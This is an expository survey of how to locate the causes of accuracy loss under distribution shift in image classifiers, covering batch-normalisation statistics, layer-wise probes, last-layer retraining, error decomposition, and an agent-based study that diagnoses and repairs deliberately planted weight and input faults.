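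When there is no shift to correct, re-estimation can still lower accuracy. Burns and Steinhardt saw accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fall from 94.8% to 92.8%. They traced this to the random cropping and flipping of training images, which had affected the stored statistics but not the new ones. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.7 points on ImageNet-v2, whose photographs closely resemble those in the original ImageNet. In the 2026 tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, it lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions, all of them lower-severity changes to brightness, fog, contrast or focus that had barely affected the network.

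A shift can also affect only part of each image. When Burns and Steinhardt blacked out a wide border around CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 65.0% with the stored statistics and 52.5% with new ones. The border changed each channel's mean, and correcting for that change distorted the values in the centre, which had needed no correction.

Mixing different shifts in the same batch causes a similar problem, because no single mean fits them all. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that networks with group or layer normalisation adapt more stably than those with batch normalisation when shifts are mixed, batches are small or classes are uneven.

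Training on far more data can remove the benefit of new batch-normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues found almost no gain for a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and a slight loss for a larger one. New statistics also can't supply features that distinguish the classes after a shift if the network hasn't learned them, as *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) points out.

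### Caused by the layers or only passed on

When re-estimation removes an error, the batch normalisation layers are its cause in the sense of repair. Yet they do the same arithmetic as before the shift, on inputs that have changed. Other repairs would work too. In the example channel, the layer could keep its stored statistics and instead use γ = 0.5 and β = −1, which gives 0.5x − 1, the same as (x − 2) / 2. *Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (2026) corrects the images before the first layer by standardising their stain colours.

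Comparing networks with and without batch normalisation is a better way to tell whether the layers add to the loss. Schneider and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They measured mean corruption error, which divides a network's error rate by AlexNet's for each corruption and averages the results. One of their networks without batch normalisation used Fixup, which chooses the starting weights so that a deep network can learn without normalisation.

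| ResNet-50 version | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 76.7% |
| Group normalisation | 72.4% |
| Fixup, no normalisation layers | 72.0% |
| Batch normalisation, re-estimated statistics | 62.2% |

The networks without stored statistics did only slightly better than the one with outdated statistics. If those statistics had caused most of the drop in performance, removing them should have helped much more. Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation is not what makes networks vulnerable to corruptions. In their view, networks without it undergo a similar internal shift that is harder to correct because it doesn't show up in stored means and variances. On this account, the problem begins in the image, and batch normalisation mostly passes it on while also providing a convenient place to correct it.

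The same comparison gives a different result for the blood cells. From Raabin-WBC to LISC, ResNet-50 lost 75 points with batch normalisation and 25 with group normalisation. The 25 points can't be due to batch normalisation, since the second network had none. Only the network with batch normalisation lost the other 50, so those layers added to the loss that the shift would have caused in any network.

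Those 50 points could come from either the stored statistics or the weights learned alongside them. Re-estimating the trained ResNet-50's statistics on LISC would help to decide which. It would be best to start with the early layers, where class proportions matter less. If accuracy rose from 23% to around 70%, the stored statistics would explain most of the extra loss. If accuracy barely changed, the convolutions would be a more likely cause, though the late layers' statistics would need a separate test on images with Raabin-WBC's class proportions.

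## Classifiers attached to earlier layers

The ResNet-50 that scored 23% on the LISC blood cells may have lost the information that separates the five cell types before the final layer, or it may have kept that information and given it the wrong weights in the final layer. New final weights would fix only the second problem, because they can't restore information that an earlier layer destroyed. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on the output of one layer, can help to tell the two cases apart.

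### Lost or misread

Suppose the last hidden layer passes two numbers to the final layer. The first, b, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second, g, is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The final layer computes b + 3g and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. For a waterbird in a forest, the result is 1 − 3 = −2, so the layer predicts "landbird" even though b is correct. A probe on the same two numbers could learn 3b + g, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the correct prediction.

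Suppose the hidden layer passes on only the sum b + g. A waterbird on land and a landbird on water both give 0, so no classifier after this layer can tell them apart. A probe one layer earlier can still distinguish them because b and g are separate there.

Fitting a probe to labelled target images tests whether any weighted sum of the layer's outputs separates the classes after the shift. Fitting it to source images is a harder test, because the same weights have to work before and after the shift. A probe fitted to source images can also repeat the network's mistake, for instance by relying on the background in Waterbirds.

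| Probe fitted to source images | Probe fitted to target images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accurate on target | accurate on target | the error arises after this layer |
| inaccurate | accurate | the classes are still separable, but with different weights |
| inaccurate | inaccurate | the information is gone, or a weighted sum can't read it |

### Intermediate Layer Classifiers

Uselis and Oh used these probes as classifiers. An Intermediate Layer Classifier takes the output of one layer in a frozen network as its input, and the later layers are discarded. They mainly used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and vision transformers. In a ResNet, they count eight layers before the final linear one. Training a probe on layer 8 is therefore the same as retraining the final layer, since both receive the same input.

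Three of their datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, contain misleading clues. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several such clues at once. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and clue that the classifier handles worst.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiCelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.9% | 46.9% | below 20.8% |
| Layer 8, source images | 79.4% | 56.0% | 20.8% |
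| Best earlier layer, source images | 87.1% | 82.0% | 46.0% |
| Layer 8, target images | 92.9% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
| Best earlier layer, target images | 93.0% | 89.7% | 79.6% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a probe on an earlier layer, fitted only to source images, came within about seven points of a probe on layer 8 fitted to target images. On MultiCelebA, the gap was 30 points.

Uselis and Oh call the source-only setting "zero-shot", but they used labelled target images to choose the best layer and the training settings. For these three datasets, they trained the target-fitted probes on those same held-out images. An engineer who had the images could fit the probe to them directly and get 93% on Waterbirds instead of 87%. The source-only result is more useful as evidence about the network, because it shows that a probe trained on source images works much better on target images at some earlier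 layer than at layer 8.

Uselis and Oh also tested other kinds of shift, including Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9 and the colour predicts the label better than the digit does in the source data. With probes fitted to target images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat layer 8 by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST, by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to pictures in 100 classes. These gains are slightly inflated because Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using the test images.

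Two checks on ResNet-18 make it unlikely that the gain on CIFAR-10-C comes from the larger outputs of earlier layers, which give a probe more numbers to work with. In one, Uselis and Oh reduced every layer's output to 512 numbers. In the other, they gave the probe a hidden layer so that it could compute more than weighted sums.

| Layer | Numbers per image | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer | Linear probe on 512 numbers |
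|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | 74.6% | 75.1% | 71.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 75.7% | 75.7% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 70.8% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 512 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 scored highest in every column. A target-fitted probe on layer 8 scored about five points lower than one on layer 6, and the more flexible probe closed hardly any of the gap. If the final weights were the only problem, probes on the two layers should have done equally well. So for these corruptions, some class information seems to disappear between layers 6 and 8, or at least to become too tangled for a small classifier trained on the available images to recover.

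### Where earlier layers don't help

Earlier layers had little or no advantage in some tests. A vision transformer gained 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C, and on CIFAR-100-C its best earlier layer was 0.2 points worse than the last one. With probes fitted to source data, the average gain was 0.91 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Uselis and Oh again used the test images to choose the layer, so gains this small may not carry over to new images. Probes generally classify images from the source distribution best at or near the last layer, as earlier work had found.

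No single layer was best across datasets, either. On CelebA, layer 5 reached 80.6% with source images, while on Waterbirds layer 7 did well. The best layer for the same corruption often differed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, although both networks were ResNet-18s. The kind of shift therefore doesn't determine which layer's class information is easiest to read.

Uselis and Oh suggest that the last features are more sensitive to the shift. For each group of images, they compared the average squared distance between training and test images with the average squared distance among training images. If these values are 14 and 10, the sensitivity is |1 − 14/10| = 0.4. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, layer 8 had clearly higher sensitivity than earlier layers for the rare groups. Sensitivity is a form of activation drift and has the limits already described, but here the drift accompanied a measured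 loss of accuracy. On the corrupted CIFAR images, layers with more drift also tended to have less accurate probes.

### Late features with the wrong final weights

Three years earlier, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that networks misled by a background usually learn the right features too, and that the error comes from how the final layer weights them. This seems to conflict with the later conclusion.

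They first took a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and, without retraining it, tested it on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. They also trained a network on pictures in which every bird matched its background. It scored 38.4% on the normal test pictures and 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had evidently learned bird features it could use once the background no longer indicated the wrong class. All these networks started from ImageNet weights, though, so some of those features may have come from ImageNet.

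Kirichenko and colleagues repair the network by discarding the final layer and fitting a new one to held-out images in which every group is equally common. They call this Deep Feature Reweighting. It raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. Lee and colleagues also found that the last layer was the best part to retrain on both datasets.

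Retraining the final layer can lower accuracy on pictures that resemble the source data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result but found mixed results on skin lesions, where patches in some pictures act as the misleading clue. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. The paper questions whether the new final layer stops using the unwanted features.

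Retraining the final layer helped much less with other shifts. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the entire network on those pictures produced a share of 81.4%. Retraining only the final layer on a mixture of normal and altered pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to just 40.7%.

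### What separates the two findings

Uselis and Oh used the trained networks that Kirichenko and colleagues had published, which makes the comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA unusually clean. With all the target images available, the best earlier layer beat layer 8 by only 0.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. The late features are sufficient on these two datasets, as the title of the 2022 paper states.

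The advantage of earlier layers appears when target images are scarce. With at most 3% of the target images, classifiers on earlier layers scored 5.7 points higher on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. Layer 8 still contains the class information, but finding weights that use it without also using the misleading clue takes more examples.

Layer 8 has a further disadvantage when only source images are available. The network may have memorised the few training pictures that break the usual pattern, such as waterbirds on land. Its last features then separate those pictures for reasons that don't apply to new ones, so a probe fitted to the same pictures learns a rule that fails on the target images. Uselis and Oh consider this a likely explanation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports a consistent result, that refitting the final layer helps rare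 groups even when the new images have the same imbalance as the training set, as long as the network hasn't trained on them. The paper also tested neural collapse, the tendency of a class's features to shrink towards a single point during training, as an alternative explanation and found no support for it.

The kind of shift also matters. In Waterbirds, the bird is intact, and only the frequency with which each background appears with it changes. Noise and blur, as in CIFAR-10-C, degrade the image of the object, and the late layers may then discard some of the remaining information. This is probably why a probe fitted to target data on layer 8 catches up on Waterbirds but not on CIFAR-10-C.

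A 2022 follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same refitting to compare features from different training methods. It found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to protect rare groups. This again suggests that much of the problem is in the final layer's weights, at least for misleading clues.

### Large pretrained transformers

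Most of the networks above were trained for the task they were tested on. For general-purpose vision transformers, the evidence on earlier layers is mixed. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) used 11 datasets to fit probes to a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They report that the deeper layers do worse as the shift from ImageNet grows. When they first fine-tuned the transformer on a dataset, the last layer was the best one to probe.

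They had no direct measure of the shift, however, so they ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning. A dataset can be hard for reasons other than the shift, so the ordering partly reflects difficulty.

In a larger study from the same year, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five types of corruption, each at three strengths. The best layer was earlier when the corruption was stronger. This is a better test because the task and source images stay the same, so the corruption must be responsible for the change in the best layer.

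But across 15 transformers and 18 datasets, the best place to attach a probe was most often in the final block. In 64.8% of the 270 combinations, the best probe read an intermediate result in the feedforward part of a block, where the transformer temporarily expands each list of numbers, rather than the block's output. Choosing the right point inside the last block generally helped more than choosing the right block and reading its output. So a poor probe result at the end of a block doesn't mean that information about the class is missing throughout the block.

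### Four parts of an error

A comparison of probes can also divide a network's error rate into parts. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, did this for networks that train on several domains and then face a new one without any adaptation. They measured four error rates, all using the features that enter the final layer:

- E₀ is the network's error on the source domains.
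- E₁ is the lowest error that a linear classifier can reach on the target domains when fitted to target features.
- E₂ is the target error of one linear classifier fitted to source and target features together.
- E₃ is the network's actual error on the target domains.

Each rate is normally at least as high as the one before, and the differences add up to E₃. The last column uses invented rates of 3%, 8%, 12% and 30%.

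| Component | Calculation | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | E₀ | the network hasn't learned the source domains | 3 points |
| Test set inseparability | E₁ − E₀ | the features don't separate the target classes | 5 points |
| Training-test misalignment | E₂ − E₁ | the features separate the target classes, but source and target need different weights | 4 points |
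| Classifier non-invariance | E₃ − E₂ | shared weights exist, but training didn't find them | 18 points |

In this example, better final weights could remove 18 of the 30 points without harming the source domains, and weights meant only for the target could remove another 4. Removing the 5 points of inseparability would require changing an earlier layer. The method can't show which layer, because it uses features from a single depth.

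Galstyan and colleagues estimated E₁ and E₂ by logistic regression, fitting on one part of the data and testing on another. This method may not find the best possible weights. In one experiment, they estimated E₂ at 12.3%, but a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the same features had an error of 9.7%, so the last component was negative.

They applied the method to seven training algorithms and two datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, they gave each of three digits a colour and changed the colours from domain to domain. The first two components of the error were close to zero, so the features separated the digits within every domain. Nearly all the error came from misalignment and poor final weights. The total error was usually above 80%, compared with about 67% for random guessing among three digits. The training colours must therefore have led the network to choose wrong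 digits.

The other dataset was Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. Inseparability was the largest component for the networks that performed well on it, so even the best final-layer weights would have left many errors. The size of this component changed a lot during training and between repeated runs. Early in training, the final-layer weights contributed most on the hospital used for the final test. The part of the network that looks responsible can therefore change within one training run, even though the shift stays the same.

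### Features that hide the domain

Many algorithms for this problem try to make features domain-invariant, so that no one could tell an image's domain from its features. The hope is that a final layer that works on the source domains will then work on every domain. Galstyan and colleagues measured invariance by fitting a linear classifier to predict the domain from the features, then subtracting the accuracy of guessing from the classifier's accuracy.

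Invariance is not sufficient for good results. A network that outputs the same features for every image is perfectly invariant but useless. Even informative features can have the same overall distribution in two domains while the features of cats in one domain match those of dogs in the other. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if the features of each class have the same distribution in all source and target domains, and the network makes no errors on the source domains, it makes none on the target either. But checking that the distributions match for each class requires labeled target images.

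In practice, training failed in two ways. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms made the source domains indistinguishable from each other but left new domains easy to recognise. The exception was an algorithm that penalises any statistical dependence between features and domain. At the right penalty strength, it achieved invariance on both source and new domains, and its error on new domains fell to 9%, the same as on the source domains. On Camelyon17, even without an invariance penalty, the features became more invariant across all hospitals as training went on, but the classes in the unseen hospitals became harder to separate.

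Galstyan and colleagues showed that a network can do well on a new hospital even if its features aren't invariant across hospitals. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only the final layer on Camelyon17. The hospitals were easy to tell apart from these features, yet the error on the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) that they trained from random weights. The two networks differ in both architecture and ImageNet training, so the gap doesn't prove that growing invariance damaged the DenseNet-121, and Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link is unclear.

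### Classes that share the same paths

A probe looks only at activations and ignores the weights that the network applies to them next. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and the weight from it to neuron i in the next layer is wᵢⱼ, the contribution along that path is

Nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · aⱼ.

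They count a path as significant for an image if

|Nᵢⱼ| > n · Σₖ Nᵢₖ,

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For every class and path, they then record the share of images in which the path is significant. If the share is p for one class and q for another, the path adds

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the distance between the two classes. For shares of 0.9 and 0.2 this is about 1.15, and for equal shares it is 0. Large distances mean that images of different classes take different paths.

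The printed threshold gives strange results. If a neuron's three inputs contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.2, so no path is significant. If they contribute 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the sum is −0.2 and the threshold is −0.6, so all three paths are significant, however small. Khaitan and Banerjee may have meant to divide by n, which would make the threshold the average contribution, but a negative sum would still make every path significant. The measure may therefore mostly reflect which neurons have a negative total.

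They tested three networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-R:

| Network | Average distance between classes, ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.121 | 0.034 | 72% |

The classes were much closer together after the shift in all three networks. Some of the reduction in distance may come from the choice of classes, since ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Khaitan and Banerjee also report that paths became less consistent within each class, as measured by entropy. In their figures, entropy rose for ResNet-50 and the transformer but fell from 0.299 to 0.265 for InceptionV3.

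A check with shuffled labels supports the measure. An InceptionV3 that had memorised random labels for ImageNet had an average distance of 0.012, barely above the 0.008 of an untrained network. Three alternative measures, including one based on activations alone, did not consistently give trained networks larger distances than untrained ones.

The method works only for fully connected layers, so in ResNet-50 it covers just the final layer. To compare two layers, Khaitan and Banerjee used a small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested it on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same task, and on matching classes from TinyImageNet.

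| Test images | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.193 | 0.087 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.116 | 0.061 |

On TinyImageNet, the last layer kept 41% of its original separation and the layer before it kept 50%, a small difference in a single network. Both layers had lost at least half, so most of the loss must have come from the activations they received, which suggests that the cause was the convolutions or the images themselves.

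### Information that the network doesn't use

An accurate probe shows that class information is readable at a layer, but the network may not use it. Kirichenko and colleagues built an extreme case by stacking two pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and an image from a harder pair of classes, such as 7 and 9 or coat and dress, below. In the source data, both halves always agreed with the label. A ResNet-20 trained on these images used only the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was 0% when the halves disagreed. Yet a logistic regression on its last convolutional features, fitted to images with balanced groups, could classify the bottom half with high accuracy. This did not work well when the bottom half was a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, so in that case the network had not learned the harder features in a readable form.

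A probe can succeed using information that the network did not learn to represent. A 7 and a 9 are fairly easy to tell apart from the pixels, and layers with random weights might preserve enough of the image for a probe to do so. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with one on an untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline and concluded that their network had learned more than a trivial representation.

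Low probe accuracy can also mislead. Even on source images, a linear probe on an early layer usually does worse than the whole network, because later layers turn edges and textures into features that a linear classifier can use. Low accuracy at conv2_x is therefore normal. A better sign of trouble is probe accuracy on target images that falls from one layer to the next where it would normally rise.

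A researcher has to change the information a probe can read and watch the class scores to find out whether the network uses it. In the bird example with the score b + 3g, changing b from 1 to −1 for the waterbird in the forest lowers the score from −2 to −4, so the network uses b, but b can't change the answer. If the final layer computed only 3g, the score would stay at −3 when b changed, even though a probe could still read b perfectly.

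The layer where a probe classifies best is also not necessarily the best layer to retrain. On CIFAR-10-C, Uselis and Oh's probes were most accurate at layer 6 of 8, whereas Lee and colleagues gained most by retraining the first block of their ResNet-26. The networks differ, but both results could hold even in the same network. Retraining the first block can stop noise from spreading through the network, while a probe on layer 6 can only use the class information that reaches that layer.

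## Planted deployment faults with a known location

If a probe works best at layer 6 under a natural shift but retraining works best in the first block, there is no way to check which layer was at fault. Researchers can get a checkable answer by damaging a working network themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) does this to a language model and calls a corrupted block of weights "a failure with a single cause by construction". Li and colleagues applied the same idea to vision models in a November 2026 preprint.

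Each damaged network went to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model plans its own steps and runs code. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent could read every weight, but it had no gradients and no copy of the original network. It could run the damaged network at most 50 times, on up to 500 images each time in the classification tests. It then had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the cause and submit a change to the weights.

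Because Li and colleagues know what they altered, they can score the diagnosis separately from the repair. A successful repair alone can't reveal the location, as the damaged last layer in Lee and colleagues' experiment showed. For every fault, Li and colleagues also worked out in advance a correct edit that restored at least 93% of the lost performance, so a failed repair counts against the method. After a natural shift, a repair may fail because no change to the weights would help.

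### Shifted images, damaged weights and misread outputs

The faults imitate mistakes that engineers make when they move a model to another system. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, measured the effect of such mistakes in phone apps. Swapping red and blue lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 7 to 19%, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered it by 21 to 39%. Neither mistake produces an error message. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) likewise found that converting a model to a phone's format can appear to succeed but produce an unexpected model.

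| Where the fault lies | Examples | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Images | reversed colour channels, photographic negative, rotation by 90° | yes, at the input level |
| Stored weights | flipped filters, permuted channels, wrong axis order, exchanged blocks, rows overwritten with noise, reset normalisation statistics | no |
| Outputs | every class number off by one | no, but it resembles an output-level shift |

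If a distribution shift is any difference between source and target images, the three faults in the first row are shifts, although Li and colleagues treat all deployment faults as different from distribution shift. The other faults leave the images unchanged. They resemble shifts because they lower accuracy, and damaged weights also make later activations drift. An engineer can tell these faults from shifts by feeding stored source images directly to the deployed network. If accuracy is still low, the fault is in the weights or in the reading of the outputs. If it recovers, the problem is in the images or in the software that prepares them.

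The three input faults apply the same reversible operation to every image, unlike fog or a new microscope. Editing conv1 and the batch normalisation after it can undo a colour swap or a negative, but undoing a rotation requires rotating the filters in every convolution. If only conv1's filters are rotated, conv1 produces a correct but rotated map, while conv2_x was trained on upright ones. If all the filters are rotated, the last block's output is rotated too, but this doesn't matter because the network averages over the grid. (In a ResNet the repair is slightly inexact, because filters that move two pixels at a time sample different positions on a rotated image.) So a pure input-level shift can require changes at every depth, and retraining one block at a time would not reveal this.

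### The first layer to leave the normal range

As a reference, the agents used the means and variances stored in ResNet-50's batch normalisation layers. In the simplest version of the comparison, the deviation of layer l is

dₗ = median over channels c of |log(v̂ₗ,c / vₗ,c)|,

where vₗ,c is the stored variance of channel c and v̂ₗ,c is the variance measured on deployment images. The logarithm treats a doubled variance and a halved one as equally large deviations, both 0.69. The rule is that the fault lies at the first layer, counted from the input, whose deviation leaves the range of the layers before it.

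Take an invented network with five layers. The third has five channels:

| Channel | Stored variance | Measured variance | Absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.10 |

The middle value is 0.92, so d₃ = 0.92. Suppose the same calculation gives these results for the whole network:

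| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.15 |

Layer 5 has the largest deviation, but the rule selects layer 3 because it is the first to exceed the earlier values. Layers 4 and 5 may deviate only because layer 3 does. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) shows why the largest deviation can mislead. When it compared two versions of the same model in different software frameworks, their outputs differed only slightly after the first activation layer, but the difference grew with depth until one version classified an image as "0" and the other as "8". When a difference grows this gradually, there may be no clear first layer.

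The rule also needs some tolerance. If layer 2 had a deviation of 0.09, it would exceed layer 1's 0.08, but nobody would call that a fault. The first layer also has no earlier layers to set a range. A later script by Li and colleagues instead looks for the first layer whose deviation is more than twice the median. In the example, the fault is early enough to affect more than half of the network, which raises the median to 0.71, and no layer exceeds twice that. The script would still test layer 3 because it also tests the three layers with the largest deviations.

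Some faults don't change the variance where they occur. If every weight in a convolution changes sign, each output changes sign but its variance stays the same. The variances start to differ only after ReLU has removed the wrong half of the values, so the formula identifies a later layer. A photographic negative likewise leaves the variances after conv1 almost unchanged. Comparing means as well solves this problem, and the agents found a reversed sign because the measured means were the negatives of the stored ones. Noise in eight of 256 filters can't change the median much, however severe the noise is, so unusually large weights are a better clue in that case.

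Qiu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running the same images through the phone version of a model and a trusted version on a workstation. For each layer, they divided the typical difference between the two outputs by the range of the layer's values. One MobileNet, a small network for phones, had 0% accuracy after conversion to 8-bit numbers. The difference jumped at its second layer, which revealed a bug in the phone software's code for the type of convolution used there. A natural shift can't cause such a jump, because both versions receive identical images. Nobody had planted this fault, so layer comparisons can work outside artificial tests, at least when a correct version of the model is available.

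### Repairs on two classifiers

Li and colleagues scored each repair by the share of the lost performance that it restored:

recovery = (edited − damaged) / (sound − damaged).

If a sound network scores 80%, the damaged one 60% and the edited one 76%, recovery is 16 / 20 = 0.8, the minimum that counted as a repair. A negative value means the edit lowered the score further.

In the first round, the agents knew that a fault existed. They worked on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with seven kinds of fault and three instances of each. The photographs came from ImageNet-v2. The table compares the agents' median recovery with that of two standard remedies, entropy minimisation and fine-tuning. Entropy minimisation adjusts the normalisation layers so that the network becomes more confident on unlabelled images. Fine-tuning here means retraining all weights on 500 labelled images.

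| Fault | ResNet-50: agent | Entropy | Fine-tuning | ViT-B/16: agent | Entropy | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed colour channels | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.03 | −0.61 |
| Photographic negative | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| Noise in eight rows | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Flipped filters | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
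| Wrong axis order | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Permuted channels | 1.00 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.36 |

The agents repaired 41 of the 42 networks. Fine-tuning was difficult because 500 images can cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and it lowered the accuracy of undamaged classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points. Li and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, but did not try this with any other single block. Surgical fine-tuning, which here would retrain only the damaged layer, might have done much better, as it did when Lee and colleagues added noise to a block.

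The row for noise shows again that a repair can succeed without identifying the fault. Entropy minimisation fully restored ResNet-50 by adjusting its normalisation layers, although the noise was in other weights.

The second round was harder because the agents didn't know whether a network had a fault, six of the 30 were sound, and some faults lowered accuracy by only a few points. The agents left all six sound networks alone and repaired nine of 12 damaged ResNets and five of 12 damaged transformers. They declared four of the damaged transformers sound, though the faults had lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On ResNets with only some of a layer's channels permuted, entropy minimisation had a median recovery of 0.72, higher than two of the three agents (0.37 and 0.47).

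Recovery is harder to interpret when the fault is small. Fine-tuning had a median recovery of −5.05 on partly permuted transformers. If a fault lowers accuracy by 2 points and fine-tuning lowers it by another 10, recovery is −10 / 2 = −5, even though most of the loss is unrelated to the fault.

Across all 183 runs, which also covered networks that label every pixel (segmentation) or draw boxes around objects (detection), the agents repaired 123 of 162 faulted models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. On classifiers alone, they repaired 67 of 90. These totals include the first round, in which the agents knew that a fault existed, and count some damaged transformers three times. Without that round, the agents repaired 82 of 120 faulted models. If the runs were independent, finding no edits to 21 sound models would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 13%.

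Success depended more on the diagnosis than on the edit. Repairs succeeded in 115 of 124 cases when the diagnosis correctly named both the mechanism and the location, in 8 of 25 when it was partly correct, and in none of 13 when it was wrong. Many of these faults have only one sensible inverse. For example, once an agent knows that a layer's filters are flipped, it can flip them back. Permuted channels are harder to repair because 256 channels have more than 10⁵⁰⁶ possible orders. The agent has to match each channel to the corresponding input of the next layer, using statistics that may not distinguish similar channels. It may therefore be unable to repair the layer fully even when it knows exactly which one is damaged.

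### What a per-layer reference contributes

All 12 faults that agents missed were in models without a usable per-layer reference. Nine were in ViT-B/16, which, unlike ResNet-50, stores no activation statistics. The other three were in an object detector whose stored statistics did not match its activations. Re-estimating the statistics on the fault-free detector lowered its score from 0.38 to about 0.12, so comparing activations against the stored statistics couldn't reveal a fault.

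But transformers differ from ResNets in many other ways, so Li and colleagues repeated the second-round transformer tests twice. One repeat used the same reference as before, and the other used activation statistics recorded from the sound network on other images. The reference was the only planned difference.

| Fault in ViT-B/16 | Repaired without reference | Repaired with reference |
|---|---|---|
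| Some channels permuted | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Two blocks exchanged | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative and transposed weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permuted channels and flipped first-layer filters | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The agents missed four faults without the reference and none with it. They had also missed three of those four in the earlier round. This comparison is better evidence than the one between architectures, though each version had only 12 damaged networks and one attempt at each.

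A simple detector with the same reference flagged all 12 damaged transformers and correctly located the fault in four of the six that had only one. It also flagged one of the three undamaged transformers. Three are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but if the rate were one in three and five of 100 deployed networks were faulty, the detector would flag those five and about 32 undamaged ones.

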